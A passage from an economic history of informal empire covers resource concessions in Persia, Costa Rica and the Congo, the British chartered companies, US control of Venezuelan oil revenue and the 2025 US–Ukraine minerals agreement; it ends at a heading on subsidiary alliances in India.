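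American officials have been fairly open about using this control. Common Dreams quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying in January that Venezuela could sell its oil as long as its policies "serve America's national interest". Rodríguez's government could hardly refuse, since American forces had just captured her predecessor and the country depended on oil income. Her brother Jorge, who led the government's delegation in talks that ended in October, has said that Venezuela would control the proceeds from its oil. This is hard to believe, because the State Department must approve each request. A list of the requests the department rejected or changed would show more clearly how far it used its power.

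The United States can have this influence while holding little money. Receipts averaged about $45 million a day, so the balance at the end of September was less than four days' income. Withholding future payments would hurt Venezuela far more than confiscating that balance. The arrangement also costs the United States little, because Venezuelan officials still pay the teachers and run the hospitals.

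Extraction through low prices would not appear in KPMG's totals. If the traders bought oil below its market price, Venezuela lost the difference before any money reached the account. A 5 per cent discount on $12.1 billion of sales would have cost it about $640 million, nearly four times the balance left in September. The report contains little about how officials made sure prices were fair.

According to the Turkish site Harici, Trump said in June that oil had repaid the cost of the military operation "28 times over". The account's figures do not support this, since almost all the money it received went back to Venezuela.

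A separate oil deal that Trump announced in August is better evidence of extraction. Rodríguez's government gave North American Blue Energy Partners, the company of Venezuelan businessman Alejandro Betancourt, 100-year rights over 17 oil fields with 65 billion barrels of proven reserves, roughly a fifth of the country's total. *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal* (Binkley, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gets 35 per cent of the company and that the United States can buy 20 per cent of its output at cost. Income Magazine's *Trump duce ”capitalismul de stat” în industria petrolieră*, citing CNBC, adds that the stake costs American taxpayers nothing and that the United States has first refusal on the other 80 per cent.

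If oil sold for $60 a barrel and cost $20 to produce, buying a fifth of the company's output at cost would be worth $8 to the United States for every barrel produced. Some of that would come from the company's other shareholders, and some could come from the Venezuelan treasury, depending on how the company is taxed. In return, Betancourt's company has promised $100 billion of investment, which might raise production enough to leave Venezuela better off. But *The Secret Terms of Trump's Venezuelan Oil Deal* (Brown, Davis and Rotella, 2026) reports that the 18-page agreement largely leaves out the Venezuelan government's role and the potential benefits to its people. The agreement also lets some investors remain anonymous behind a holding company in Barbados.

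## Concessions and resource enclaves

A concession is a contract in which a state grants a foreign firm rights over a resource or area for a fixed term. Since the nineteenth century, firms have used concessions to take oil, metals and crops out of countries that neither they nor their home governments wanted to rule. The 100-year rights over Venezuelan oil fields are an unusually long concession.

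Oil and minerals suit informal empire because they come from a few small sites and leave by one or two routes, which a small force can guard. The firm holding the concession sells to foreign customers and can bring engineers from home, so the wealth and education of the local population matter little to it. It needs a site, a route to the sea and someone in the capital with the authority to sign the concession. A plantation needs many more workers, but its fields, railway and port can still form an enclave with closer ties to foreign markets than to the local economy.

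In Persia (now Iran), a concession that formed an enclave lasted much longer than one that affected the whole country. In 1890 the shah gave a British company a monopoly over the country's tobacco. This affected growers, merchants and smokers in every province, and a national boycott made him cancel it within two years. The oil concession of 1901 at first affected only a few districts in the west and south-west, and it lasted fifty years with one major revision.

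### The D'Arcy concession

In 1900 a Persian official, Antoine Kitabgi, looked in Europe for someone to finance a search for oil. He found William Knox D'Arcy, who had made a fortune from an Australian gold mine and would never visit Persia. Kitabgi also won over the Persian court, "not even forgetting the personal servant who brings His Majesty's pipe", as the British minister in Tehran wrote in a letter quoted in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *D'Arcy, William Knox*. The shah signed the oil concession in May 1901.

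The contract, reproduced in Milestone Documents' *D'Arcy Concession*, gave D'Arcy the exclusive right to find, produce and sell Persian oil and gas for 60 years. It covered about 1.24 million square kilometres, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *D'Arcy concession centennial and OPEC today*. D'Arcy left out the five northern provinces to avoid antagonising Russia, but the shah promised not to let anyone else build a pipeline to the southern coast. Any oil Russians found in the north would have had no outlet to the Persian Gulf.

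D'Arcy got uncultivated state land free and paid no taxes or customs duties. The Persian government had to protect his staff and works. In return, it would receive £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares, a small fixed annual fee and 16 per cent of net profits. Persians were to fill all but the technical and supervisory jobs. After 60 years, the wells and buildings would pass to the state free of charge.

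Persia risked little of its own money in the search, while D'Arcy had spent more than £225,000 by 1905 and could raise no more. The Royal Navy expected to switch from coal to oil, so it put him in touch with Burmah Oil, a British company that helped to finance further drilling. In May 1908, when the backers were close to giving up, the drillers struck a large reservoir at Masjed Soleyman in the south-west. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company took over the concession the next year, and in 1914 the British government bought a majority of the company's voting shares.

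Suppose the company then made a net profit of £1 million in a year. Persia would receive £160,000. If the company kept £340,000 for new wells and paid the other £500,000 to its shareholders, the British government, with 51 per cent of the shares, would receive £255,000. The government would earn more as a shareholder than Persia would as the owner of the oil, although the government had invested capital.

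The British government was also a major customer, because it had signed a long-term contract for naval fuel when it bought the shares. If the navy bought 100,000 tons at £1 a ton below the market price, it saved £100,000, and Persia's share of the profits fell by £16,000. Persia's share also depended on how net profit was calculated, which Persia and the company argued over for years.

### From the 1933 revision to the 1954 settlement

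Persia's oil income fell from nearly £1.3 million for 1930 to about £307,000 for 1931, as the Depression cut the company's profits. In November 1932 the new shah, Reza, cancelled the concession. Britain took the dispute to the League of Nations, and the two sides agreed on new terms in April 1933.

The new agreement, in Qatar Digital Library's *File 82/34 II (F 94) APOC Concession*, gave Persia four shillings (a fifth of a pound) for each ton of oil sold, plus 20 per cent of the company's distributions to ordinary shareholders above £671,250. The table compares the old and new terms in two invented years, a slump and a boom, leaving out smaller payments. It assumes that distributions are below that threshold in the slump and £5 million above it in the boom.

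| Year | Oil sold | Net profit | Persia's income on 1901 terms | Persia's income on 1933 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 5 million tons | £2 million | £320,000 | £1 million |
| Boom | 20 million tons | £60 million | £9.6 million | £5 million |

The new formula protected Iran against another slump but gave it less of the gains from a boom, such as the one that followed the Second World War. The British government also urged companies to hold down their dividends, which reduced the payments to Iran. In the late 1940s Britain collected more in tax from the company than Iran received in royalties.

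The company's biggest gain in 1933 was a longer concession. Under D'Arcy's contract, its works would have passed to Iran in 1961, but the new agreement ran until 1993. The concession area shrank to about 260,000 square kilometres, but the company lost little because it could choose which land to keep.

In December 1950 American companies agreed to share their Saudi profits equally with the Saudi government. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, formerly Anglo-Persian, was slow to offer the same, and in March 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the industry. Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister the following month. British ministers considered seizing the refinery at Abadan but dropped the idea after the United States opposed it. The company withdrew its technicians and threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil. The other large oil companies stayed away,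 since they could get more oil from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and Iran's exports almost stopped.

In August 1953 American and British intelligence helped royalists and army officers overthrow Mosaddegh. The settlement that followed in 1954 left Iran the formal owner of its oil but put a consortium of foreign companies in charge of production. Iran received half the profits. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum, lost its monopoly but received 40 per cent of the consortium. American companies had another 40 per cent, and Shell and a French company had the rest.

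### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a contract like D'Arcy's is an "obsolescing bargain," in which terms that both sides accept at the start become hard for the firm to defend once it has invested.

Suppose a company could develop an oil field for £10 million. It expects to sell £3 million of oil a year, with running costs of £1 million, and it wants at least £1.5 million a year to justify the risk. The host government can therefore ask for at most £500,000 a year without deterring the company. Once the company has built the wells and pipeline, it cannot move them. It is then better off staying as long as it more than covers its running costs, so the host can demand almost £2 million a year. If the field succeeds, the uncertainty that justified the original terms is also gone.

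Some of Iran's history fits this. D'Arcy got generous terms when nobody knew whether he would find oil, and Iran demanded more after the company had found it and built one of the world's largest refineries. But the company had sunk a great deal of capital in Iran by 1933, and it still won a 32-year extension of its concession. When Iran took over the entire operation in 1951, it was worse off for the next three years.

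Iran had the wells and the refinery but no tankers or customers, and buyers had other suppliers. The company also had the backing of a government willing to help overthrow Iran's. Vernon's argument works best where the host can run the industry and sell the output without the firm, and where the firm's home state will not intervene. By 1973 Iran was closer to that position, and the shah made the consortium hand over control of production.

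### United Fruit in Costa Rica

How an enclave affects its residents is a separate question from how the company and the government divide the profits. The United Fruit Company, an American firm, grew bananas on about 9 per cent of Costa Rica's territory. From 1899 to 1984 it was the only employer on its land and required its workers to live there.

Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, use a stretch of the company's boundary that a 1904 decree redrew after a dispute with the government. The new line roughly followed a river but went around existing plots. Height, slope and temperature were similar on both sides, and hardly anyone had lived there before the company arrived. This allows a method called regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden change at a boundary:

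*household outcome = γ × inside company land + smooth effect of location + controls + error.*

γ measures the jump at the line. The data cover 8,786 households within 5 kilometres of the line, from four censuses between 1973 and 2011. Households on the company's side were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor, compared with an average poverty rate of 48 per cent. A household counted as poor if it fell short in housing, sanitation, education or capacity to consume. Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"*, repeat the test with false boundaries 2 and 4 kilometres away and find no clear jump at any of them. They also find that the former company land is 21 per cent brighter at night, which they take to mean about 6 per cent more output.

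The likely cause is the company's spending on schools and hospitals. It sometimes spent twice as much per pupil or patient as the government did. In its reports from the 1920s, the company complained that labourers kept leaving. Many could earn good wages in the coffee harvest, so the company tried to keep them by providing for their families.

### Rubber in the Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the exclusive right to collect rubber in two northern river basins. The state took only 2 per cent of their profits, but Leopold himself held a majority stake in both.

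The companies demanded rubber as a tax, about 4 kilograms from each man every two weeks. In one district, gathering it took ten days out of every fourteen. Lowes and Montero (2021) report in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that each collection post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and 65 to 100 more in the surrounding villages. The sentries flogged or killed men who fell short and held their families hostage. They also imprisoned or replaced uncooperative chiefs. In July 1902 there were 44 chiefs in prison around a single post. The companies left in 1906, when they had almost exhausted the rubber and criticism in Europe was growing.

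Lowes and Montero also compare people on either side of the concession boundaries. Leopold's officials had defined the concessions by river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior, so villages just inside and just outside should have been similar beforehand. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, against an average of five. They also had less wealth, measured by household possessions. Lowes and Montero report a gap of about 26 per cent, though an exact conversion of their estimate gives 23 per cent. Children inside were also shorter for their age.

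River basins may differ from the land around them for other reasons, but Lowes and Montero tested other large basins in the country and found smaller effects in most of them. They have no records of who fled during the rubber years. They cite an estimate that ten million people, half the population of the whole Congo, died between 1880 and 1920. That number is very uncertain because there was no census at the start, but a survey of people alive in 2007 would miss those deaths however carefully it compared the villages.

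Part of the damage seems to have lasted through local government. Lowes and Montero interviewed people in Gemena, a town near one of the boundaries, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they were responsible for fewer public services. This fits the companies' practice of removing chiefs who protected their people and installing men who enforced the quota.

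### Why the outcomes differed

United Fruit had to attract workers in Costa Rica, because labourers who disliked the company could pick coffee instead. In the Congo, Abir and Anversoise used their own village censuses to force people to stay, and chiefs had to answer for missing men.

Costa Rica and the Congo also differed in who held coercive power. In 1904 the Costa Rican government decided a land dispute against the company and banned the resale of the land to foreigners. In the Congo, the state sent its own soldiers when the companies' sentries met resistance, and the man who controlled the state profited from the rubber.

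Using an economic model, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten estimate that United Fruit raised welfare in Costa Rica as a whole by 2.9 per cent, but would have lowered it by 6 per cent if workers had been half as mobile. This supports the explanation that the company's effect on welfare depended on workers' mobility, although the less mobile case is hypothetical and the result relies on the model's assumptions.

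The crops may also explain some of the difference. Bananas needed railways and a permanent workforce, so healthy workers and good transport were worth paying for. Wild rubber needed almost no investment and soon ran out. Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken found that Javanese villages the Dutch had forced to grow sugar are better off today because of the factories and other industry that came with it. This suggests that what a company builds can affect later living standards even where it used force. These later benefits do not lessen the harm to the people who were forced to work.

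### How much governing an enclave requires

A company running an enclave avoids the cost of governing most of the surrounding country, but not the site itself. A typical United Fruit farm of 324 hectares set aside about 8 for a camp and other buildings, with housing, a shop, a school, an electric plant and sewers. The company did many of the jobs of a local council there, without elections. Unlike a government, it could end its responsibility for the residents by leaving, as it did in 1984.

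Policing was harder to avoid, because D'Arcy's contract left it to Persia and the shah had little authority in the south-west. The oil company paid leaders of the Bakhtiari, the main local tribal confederation, to guard the wells, and gave them a small share in the business. In 1907 Britain also sent a few Indian cavalrymen to protect the drillers. These guards covered a small area and relied on local intermediaries, so they cost far less than garrisoning Persia would have. Abir and Anversoise needed many more armed men because they took rubber from thousands of scattered households, and they held the powers of a government over the villages, much like a chartered company.

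An enclave also depends on a government that will honour its contract, and foreign powers have sometimes replaced governments that would not, as they did in Iran in 1953. The next year the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken uncultivated land from United Fruit. Historians disagree about whether the company's interests or Washington's fear of communism mattered more, but the new government returned the land. In both cases the firm's home state or that state's ally paid for the intervention, so the cost did not appear in the firm's accounts.

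### The US–Ukraine minerals agreement of 2025

The agreement that the United States and Ukraine signed on 30 April 2025 looks very different from D'Arcy's because it sets up an investment fund instead of handing over an oilfield or a mine. Ukraine pays half of the state's revenue from new natural-resource licences into the fund (Perepechko, *The Cabinet of Ministers has published the full text of the agreement*). According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Key points of the Subsoil Agreement between Ukraine and the United States* (2025), each country has half of the fund and neither has a majority vote. Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said Ukraine would keep ownership of its resources and decide which ones to develop (UNITED24 Media, *US and Ukraine Sign Historic Minerals Deal*, 2025).

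Suppose new licences bring the Ukrainian state $100 million in a year, and it pays half into the fund. If the United States contributed nothing and the two countries later divided the money equally, Ukraine would lose $25 million. An equal American contribution would remove that loss. But new American military aid counts as a contribution under the agreement, so Ukraine could end up paying for weapons with part of its mineral revenue.

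The signed text leaves much of this open. *US-Ukraine Minerals Deal* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the text as a framework for a more detailed document governing the fund. How the two countries value military aid and share profits could matter more than the equal votes.

The United States had considerable leverage. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, it suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. But Ukraine had already rejected a demand for $500 billion in resources in return for past aid, and the final agreement created no debt. CSIS's *What to Know About the Signed U.S.-Ukraine Minerals Deal* (2025) considers the result more favourable to Ukraine than earlier versions. Ukraine could evidently refuse particular terms, but it is much less clear that it could have refused any deal. Kyiv Independent's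 *The full text of the US-Ukraine minerals agreement* points out that Ukraine did not obtain concrete security guarantees.

Investors still have to be persuaded to build the mines. CSIS lists outdated geological surveys, a damaged energy system and the risk of further attack among the obstacles. By Vernon's reasoning, Ukraine's bargaining position should improve once investors have spent their money, but less so if Ukraine still depends on American weapons.

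## Chartered companies: conquest and government on private account

Chartered companies were private firms that their home states licensed to trade in a region and often to tax, make war and govern there. Some governed whole countries, whereas United Fruit and Anglo-Persian ran small sites inside countries that had their own governments. The largest chartered company, the English East India Company, came to rule more people than any government in Europe.

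The East India Company's rule in Bengal looked like informal empire from London, because the British state had no officials to pay and no provinces to defend there. But Bengali peasants who owed tax to the Company lived under direct foreign rule.

### The bargain

The home state usually gave the company a monopoly on its subjects' trade in the region and the right to make treaties and raise soldiers. The company needed the monopoly because its shareholders paid for forts and patrols that made trade safer for everyone. Without the monopoly, a rival merchant could have used the same guarded river and undersold the company.

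Investors took the financial risk. Joint-stock companies could "draw funds from pretty much anywhere and anyone", the historian Philip Stern writes in *Empire, Incorporated*, as quoted by Publishers Weekly. Each shareholder put up a small part of the money, so together they could survive losses that would have ruined a family firm.

In return, the state gained a claim against its rivals. The Imperial British East Africa Company's charter of 1888, printed in The Gazette, allowed the company to fly its own flag if the design showed it was British. A German officer who saw the flag would know the territory was taken, although Parliament had voted no money for it. The Crown could also end such an arrangement, since the Royal Niger Company's charter of 1886, printed in The Gazette, allowed it to revoke the company's powers whenever it thought this expedient.

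Ministers could disown what a company did. At the end of 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, who administered Rhodesia for the British South Africa Company, led about 500 men into the Transvaal, a Boer republic, to support a rising that never happened. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, condemned the raid, although he had known about plans for the rising. Fernandes's *The state as sleeping partner* quotes an official who wrote that there were "some things which a Government cannot do officially". He thought private people should take the lead in these while the state stayed in the background until it had to step in.

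### The East India Company and the conquest of Bengal

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half it held little more than fortified trading posts in India, chiefly at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta. It bought cotton cloth, silk and saltpetre there, mostly with silver from Europe. In 1717 the Mughal emperor, the nominal overlord of most of India, let it trade in Bengal free of duty for 3,000 rupees a year. Company employees also traded for themselves, and many used the Company's passes to avoid duties on their private goods, depriving Bengal's ruler of revenue.

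That ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daula, captured Calcutta in 1756 after the Company had strengthened its fort without his permission. Robert Clive, a Company officer, helped retake the city early in 1757 and then joined bankers and courtiers in a plot against the nawab. At Plassey on 23 June, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army perhaps fifteen times as large. Much of that army never fought, because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to stand aside. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums.

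At this stage the Company controlled Bengal informally, through a ruler who owed it his throne. In 1760 it replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim, who was less compliant. He abolished internal duties for all merchants so that Indian traders could compete with the Company's men on equal terms. The Company went to war with him over this, and in 1764 it defeated him and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, at Buxar.

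In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa. Clive sent the directors in London this forecast for the coming year.

| Item | Million rupees |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 25.0 |
| Civil and military costs in peacetime | −6.0 |
| Allowance to the nawab | −4.2 |
| Tribute to the emperor | −2.6 |
| Surplus for the Company | 12.2 |

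Clive expected the Company to keep nearly half of what it collected, or about £1.65 million a year. The actual surplus was much smaller, mainly because the army cost far more than he had allowed for.

The grant changed what Bengal received for its exports. Suppose a weaver sold the Company cloth for 100 rupees. Before Plassey, the Company would usually have paid with silver shipped from Europe, so Bengal gained silver in exchange for the cloth. After 1765, the Company could collect 100 rupees in tax from the weaver's district and use that to buy the cloth. The weaver still got paid, but with the district's own money, so Bengal as a whole received nothing from abroad for the cloth. Calculating how much India paid Britain in total is a separate task that must also account for what the government spent inside India.

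### The Bengal famine of 1770

The Company took the revenue but left policing and criminal justice to the nawab. An Indian official, Muhammad Reza Khan, ran both sides of the government as deputy to both the Company and the nawab. The Company's directors judged their men in Calcutta largely by the surplus they produced, while the nawab, who was formally responsible for order, lived on an allowance from the Company.

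The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and by the following summer people were dying in huge numbers. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought that a third of the population had died, and later writers put that at about ten million people. There was no census, and the historian Rajat Datta has argued that little more than one million died.

Tax collection hardly eased. W. W. Hunter, a British official who studied the district records in the 1860s, found that the Company waived less than 5 per cent of the land tax in the worst year and raised the tax by 10 per cent for the next. Hastings told the directors in 1772 that collections in 1771 had exceeded those of 1768 because officials had "violently kept up" the revenue. One method was to make surviving villagers pay the tax of neighbours who had died or fled.

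In 1771, London newspapers printed a description of the famine by a Company employee in Calcutta. Morrisette's *No Occasion for Coffins* attributes the disaster to drought, greed and mismanagement. The directors also knew of complaints about the grain trade. The Company dispatches listed in Famine Tales' *Sources at the British Library* mention a grain monopoly that worsened the famine, and charges of oppression against Reza Khan. He lost his office, though an inquiry later cleared him.

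The Company did not cause the drought, and a nawab with full powers might also have taxed too hard. But he would have had to live in the depopulated province, whereas most Company officials hoped to go home rich within a few years. The division of powers also let the Company treat relief as somebody else's duty while it held most of the money to pay for it.

### From a government loan to Crown rule

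Clive's forecast encouraged others to claim part of the surplus before it existed. From 1767 the British government took £400,000 a year from the Company, and shareholders had raised their dividend to 12.5 per cent by 1771. Meanwhile a war with Mysore, in southern India, drained the Company's treasury.

Officials in Calcutta covered their shortages by selling bills of exchange. An employee who wanted to send his fortune home paid rupees into the Company's treasury there and received a bill payable in London. The directors therefore had to pay the bills in sterling after the rupees had already been spent on soldiers. Large sums fell due in 1772, when the Company had warehouses full of unsold tea and a banking crisis had made credit scarce.

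Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividends to 6 per cent until it repaid the loan. An accompanying law, the Regulating Act, created a governor-general and a supreme court at Calcutta. In 1784 another act put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants in 1813, and in 1833 it ended the Company's monopoly in China and told it to stop trading altogether.

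For its last 25 years in power, the Company governed its Indian territories and paid its shareholders 10.5 per cent a year out of Indian taxes. Ministers already made most of the important decisions. Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied in 1857, and a wider rebellion followed across northern India. The next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories to the Crown, which also took over the Company's treaties with the Indian princes who still ruled their own states.

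The British Treasury avoided much of the cost. Parliament charged India for suppressing the rebellion and, in 1874, used Indian funds to redeem the shareholders' stock for £12 million, twice its face value. This was possible because India had a large revenue and an administration that could collect it. The African companies of the 1880s operated where no such revenue existed.

### The Royal Niger Company

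Britain revived the chartered company when European powers were competing for African territory that Parliament did not want to pay for. George Goldie merged the British trading firms on the Niger and collected treaties from local rulers before his company received its charter in July 1886. In 1899 the chancellor of the exchequer, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, told Parliament that the company had secured about half a million square miles and perhaps 30 million people for Britain (Hansard, *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund*).

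The company earned its income from trade, mainly in palm products, and from customs duties that it could spend only on government. *Nigerian Enterprise* puts the duties at £90,000 a year in the later years. The charter forbade a monopoly, but the company did not need a formal one because the duties favoured it over its rivals. A rival who paid £100 in duty lost that money, while £100 paid on the company's own goods moved from its trading account to its administrative account, where it funded police and stations that also protected the company's trade.

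In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, the Irish MP John Dillon read out accounts showing that other traders paid £2,993 in duties and licence fees in 1887, while the company paid £49,066. By 1897 the company's payments had risen to £93,416 and those of all other traders combined had fallen to £232.

Shareholders received 6 per cent a year on a paid-up capital of £500,000. Dillon calculated that they had put in only about £160,000 in cash, which would make the return nearer 19 per cent. But his figure left out shares that the company had issued to buy competitors, and those businesses had value.

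The people of Brass, in the Niger delta, had lived by carrying British goods inland and palm oil back to the coast. Brass belonged to a neighbouring British protectorate, so the company's new customs border cut its people off from their markets. In January 1895 their king, Koko, attacked the company's headquarters at Akassa. The Royal Navy destroyed his capital in return, and Britain fined Brass £500. Koko rejected Britain's terms. He killed himself in exile in 1898, according to Africa Is Country's *Who sold Nigeria to the British for £865k in 1899?* (2014).

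British public anger over this war probably weakened the company, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, listed the rising and the trading monopoly among his reasons for revoking the charter. Africa Is a Country attributes the end of the charter to that anger, but the charter lasted another four years after the attack. Hicks Beach gave more weight to France, whose expeditions were approaching the company's territory from the west and north. He believed the company's officers thought too much about local trade for Britain to trust them with a dispute that could start a European war.

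Britain therefore raised its own frontier force in the late 1890s. Imperial officers now dealt with the French while company officers dealt with Africans, often in the same places. Once the government was paying for the soldiers, it had less to gain from leaving customs duties to the company.

### The Imperial British East Africa Company

The Imperial British East Africa Company had a much poorer business. Its main revenue came from customs on a ten-mile-wide strip of coast that it leased from the Sultan of Zanzibar. By 1895 the customs brought in about £15,000 a year and the rent was £11,000, which would leave £4,000 for everything else. In 1891 the company had put its administrative costs at £40,000 a year, according to a summary of its correspondence in the IBEA Co. papers at SOAS. Its trade brought in far too little to cover the difference, and it never paid a dividend.

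Expanding into Uganda ruined the company. It sent an expedition there in 1890, partly to keep the Germans out, but porters had to carry everything some 800 miles from the coast on their heads. In 1892 the company asked for help in raising a loan of £200,000 to cover five years. It suggested that it could otherwise surrender its charter and go back to coastal trade, which was profitable. In a letter to the company's founder that June (*P.L. MacDermott to William Mackinnon*), MacDermott blamed "great external pressure" for the move into Uganda and wrote that governing the country was beyond a private company's means.

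The company was defending its decision to leave, so it had reason to exaggerate the pressure. Sir Edward Grey told the Commons in 1895 that ministers had encouraged it only as they encouraged other British enterprises. Hansard also records a harsher view from the radical Henry Labouchere, who said the company had promised to protect Ugandan chiefs and "sneaked out of the country" when the speculation turned bad. Both men had a point. The government did not think it could abandon Uganda as well, so it declared a protectorate there in 1894.

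The company gave up the rest of its territory in 1895 for £250,000. Zanzibar supplied £200,000 and Parliament only £50,000, but the British government also committed itself to paying Zanzibar £17,000 a year in rent and interest, spending £30,000 a year on administration and building a railway to Uganda. In 1899 Dillon estimated that the territory had already cost Britain £5 million.

### The British South Africa Company

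Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, chartered in 1889, occupied what became Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in the hope of finding gold. It sold land and mining rights, held railway interests and taxed both settlers and African households. The gold disappointed investors. By the early 1920s the company had raised and spent nearly £14.5 million. It paid its first dividend, a small one, only as its rule was ending.

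Conquest also provoked revolt. After destroying the Ndebele kingdom in 1893, the company took land and cattle from the Ndebele and forced Africans to work for settlers. In March 1896 the Ndebele rose against it, followed by the Shona. Jameson had taken most of the local police on his raid, leaving few men to resist the rising, and Britain had to send troops.

Shareholders tolerated years of deficits because they expected to profit when Southern Rhodesia's revenue caught up with spending. The settlers, who had gained seats in its legislature, did not want their taxes to fund dividends in London. Koke (2024), in *Unfulfilled Promises and Desires*, traces how disputes over the tax system shaped the politics of the colony's government.

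In 1918 Britain's highest colonial court, the Privy Council, ruled that the unsold land belonged to the Crown. Shareholders lost the asset from which they had hoped to recover their money, but the ruling also entitled the company to claim its accumulated administrative losses from the Crown. It asked for £7,866,000, and a royal commission awarded £4,435,000 in 1921, according to the newspaper report *South Africa*. The settlers voted for self-government in 1922.

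The final settlement, set out in Hansard (1923), gave the company £3.75 million. The new government of Southern Rhodesia had to supply £2 million of this, so the Treasury's net payment was £1.75 million. The Treasury also gave up its claim to the nearly £2 million it had advanced to the company during the First World War. In Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia), which the Crown took over in 1924, the company was to receive half the net revenue from unsold land for 40 years.

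The company also kept its mineral rights. Northern Rhodesia turned out to have some of the world's richest copper deposits, and the company collected royalties on the copper until the eve of Zambia's independence in 1964. It had never made much money while it governed central Africa, but it became very profitable after others took over the government.

### Why the Treasury paid

| Company | Years of rule | Dividends | Agreed payment |
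|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Niger | 1886–1899 | 6 per cent a year | £865,000 |
| Imperial British East Africa | 1888–1895 | None | £250,000, including £50,000 from Parliament |
| British South Africa | 1889–1924 | None until the early 1920s | £3.75 million, including £2 million from Southern Rhodesia |

The £865,000 price of the successful company, the Royal Niger Company, is the hardest to explain, since the Crown had reserved the right to revoke its charter. Of that sum, £300,000 paid off a debt secured on the company's customs duties, and another £300,000 covered its past spending on administration, with interest. A further £150,000 was for land, mineral rights and disruption to business, and £115,000 was for buildings, boats and weapons. The company also kept its trading business and gained the right to half of any mineral royalties from part of Northern Nigeria for 99 years.

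Hicks Beach defended the second £300,000 by arguing that a company that expected to lose its charter would have spent only what it needed to protect its trade, whereas this one had expected to stay and had put trading profits into the territory. His reasoning is sound but incomplete. No company will build courthouses that the state can take without compensation, but a company that expects compensation can spend too freely, because the public will cover its losses while its shareholders keep the profits.

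Dillon thought the administrative loss was "bogus", because the company decided how to divide its income between trade and government. According to his figures, it had lost £300,000 on administration over eleven years while making £500,000 from trade. Labouchere added that the company's share price had roughly doubled since the summer of 1897, which suggests that investors expected generous terms.

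Each buy-out also strengthened the next company's claim. In 1895 The Spectator thought the government had treated the East Africa Company roughly for fear of setting a precedent. The magazine also doubted whether anyone could value sovereign rights, since it was unclear whether even an official's house was company property or a public trust. Dillon warned in 1899 that the Niger terms would one day lead the South Africa Company to demand £10 million. The company did later demand payment, but for a smaller sum.

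The government recorded the money it had paid the Niger company as a debt of Nigeria, which it expected the territory to repay. In 1904 a member of Parliament asked what the government had received in return. The chancellor replied that the payment had bought the company's administrative powers, not its shares, so there were no dividends to collect (Hansard, 1904).

The Liberal leader Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman thought the deeper problem was that Parliament had never chosen these commitments. He said in the Niger debate that chartered companies "insidiously led on" the country to expand its responsibilities without knowing what it was taking on. Hicks Beach insisted that Britain had been responsible for the territory all along, so taking it over added no new responsibility. If so, the charter had only postponed the cost and let a company's directors help decide its size.

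### Agents of the state or powers in their own right

Two recent books reject the idea that these companies were merely tools of governments. *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman 2020) argues that "company-states" drove European expansion from the seventeenth century more than sovereign states did. It calls them "syncretic Frankenstein monsters" (quoted on the review site Connections) because they combined features now assigned to either states or firms. Stern, who coined the term "company-state", treats the East India Company as a political body from the start. It governed towns and judged their residents long before Plassey. *Empire, Incorporated* (Stern 2023) extends the argument to British colonialism in general, claiming that corporations drove both expansion and government.

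The best evidence of who was in charge comes from cases where a company and its home government disagreed. No minister ordered Clive to overthrow the nawab, and a letter to London took about six months, so the decision was the Company's. But a Royal Navy squadron and some of the king's soldiers helped him retake Calcutta and march on Bengal's capital, so the conquest was not entirely private. After 1765 the Company had its own taxes and a growing army, and ministers mostly learned of its wars after they had begun. Ministers imposed terms on the Company in 1773 because it needed their money.

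The African companies had less freedom. The East Africa Company could not stay in Uganda without public money, and the government stopped the Niger Company from dealing with the French as it liked. The South Africa Company started a private war in the Transvaal, but it lost within days and soon afterwards needed British troops to save its colony. "Outsourcing" is a fair description of what ministers hoped for in the 1880s, but it fits eighteenth-century Bengal less well, because the East India Company conquered that rich province before the British government had decided whether it wanted one.

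## Protectorates and indirect rule through local rulers

The treaties that the British Crown inherited from the East India Company left princes governing hundreds of Indian states. Under most of these treaties, the prince kept his throne, his revenue and his authority over his subjects. In exchange, Britain controlled his relations with other states, limited his army and could overrule him on matters it cared about. Britain exercised this control through a resident, a British official stationed at or near the prince's court.

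The resident was officially an adviser, but the government he reported to could back his advice with troops. How much the prince governed depended on how often that advice amounted to an order. Some residents intervened mainly in succession disputes, while others drew up the budget.

### Subsidiary alliances in India

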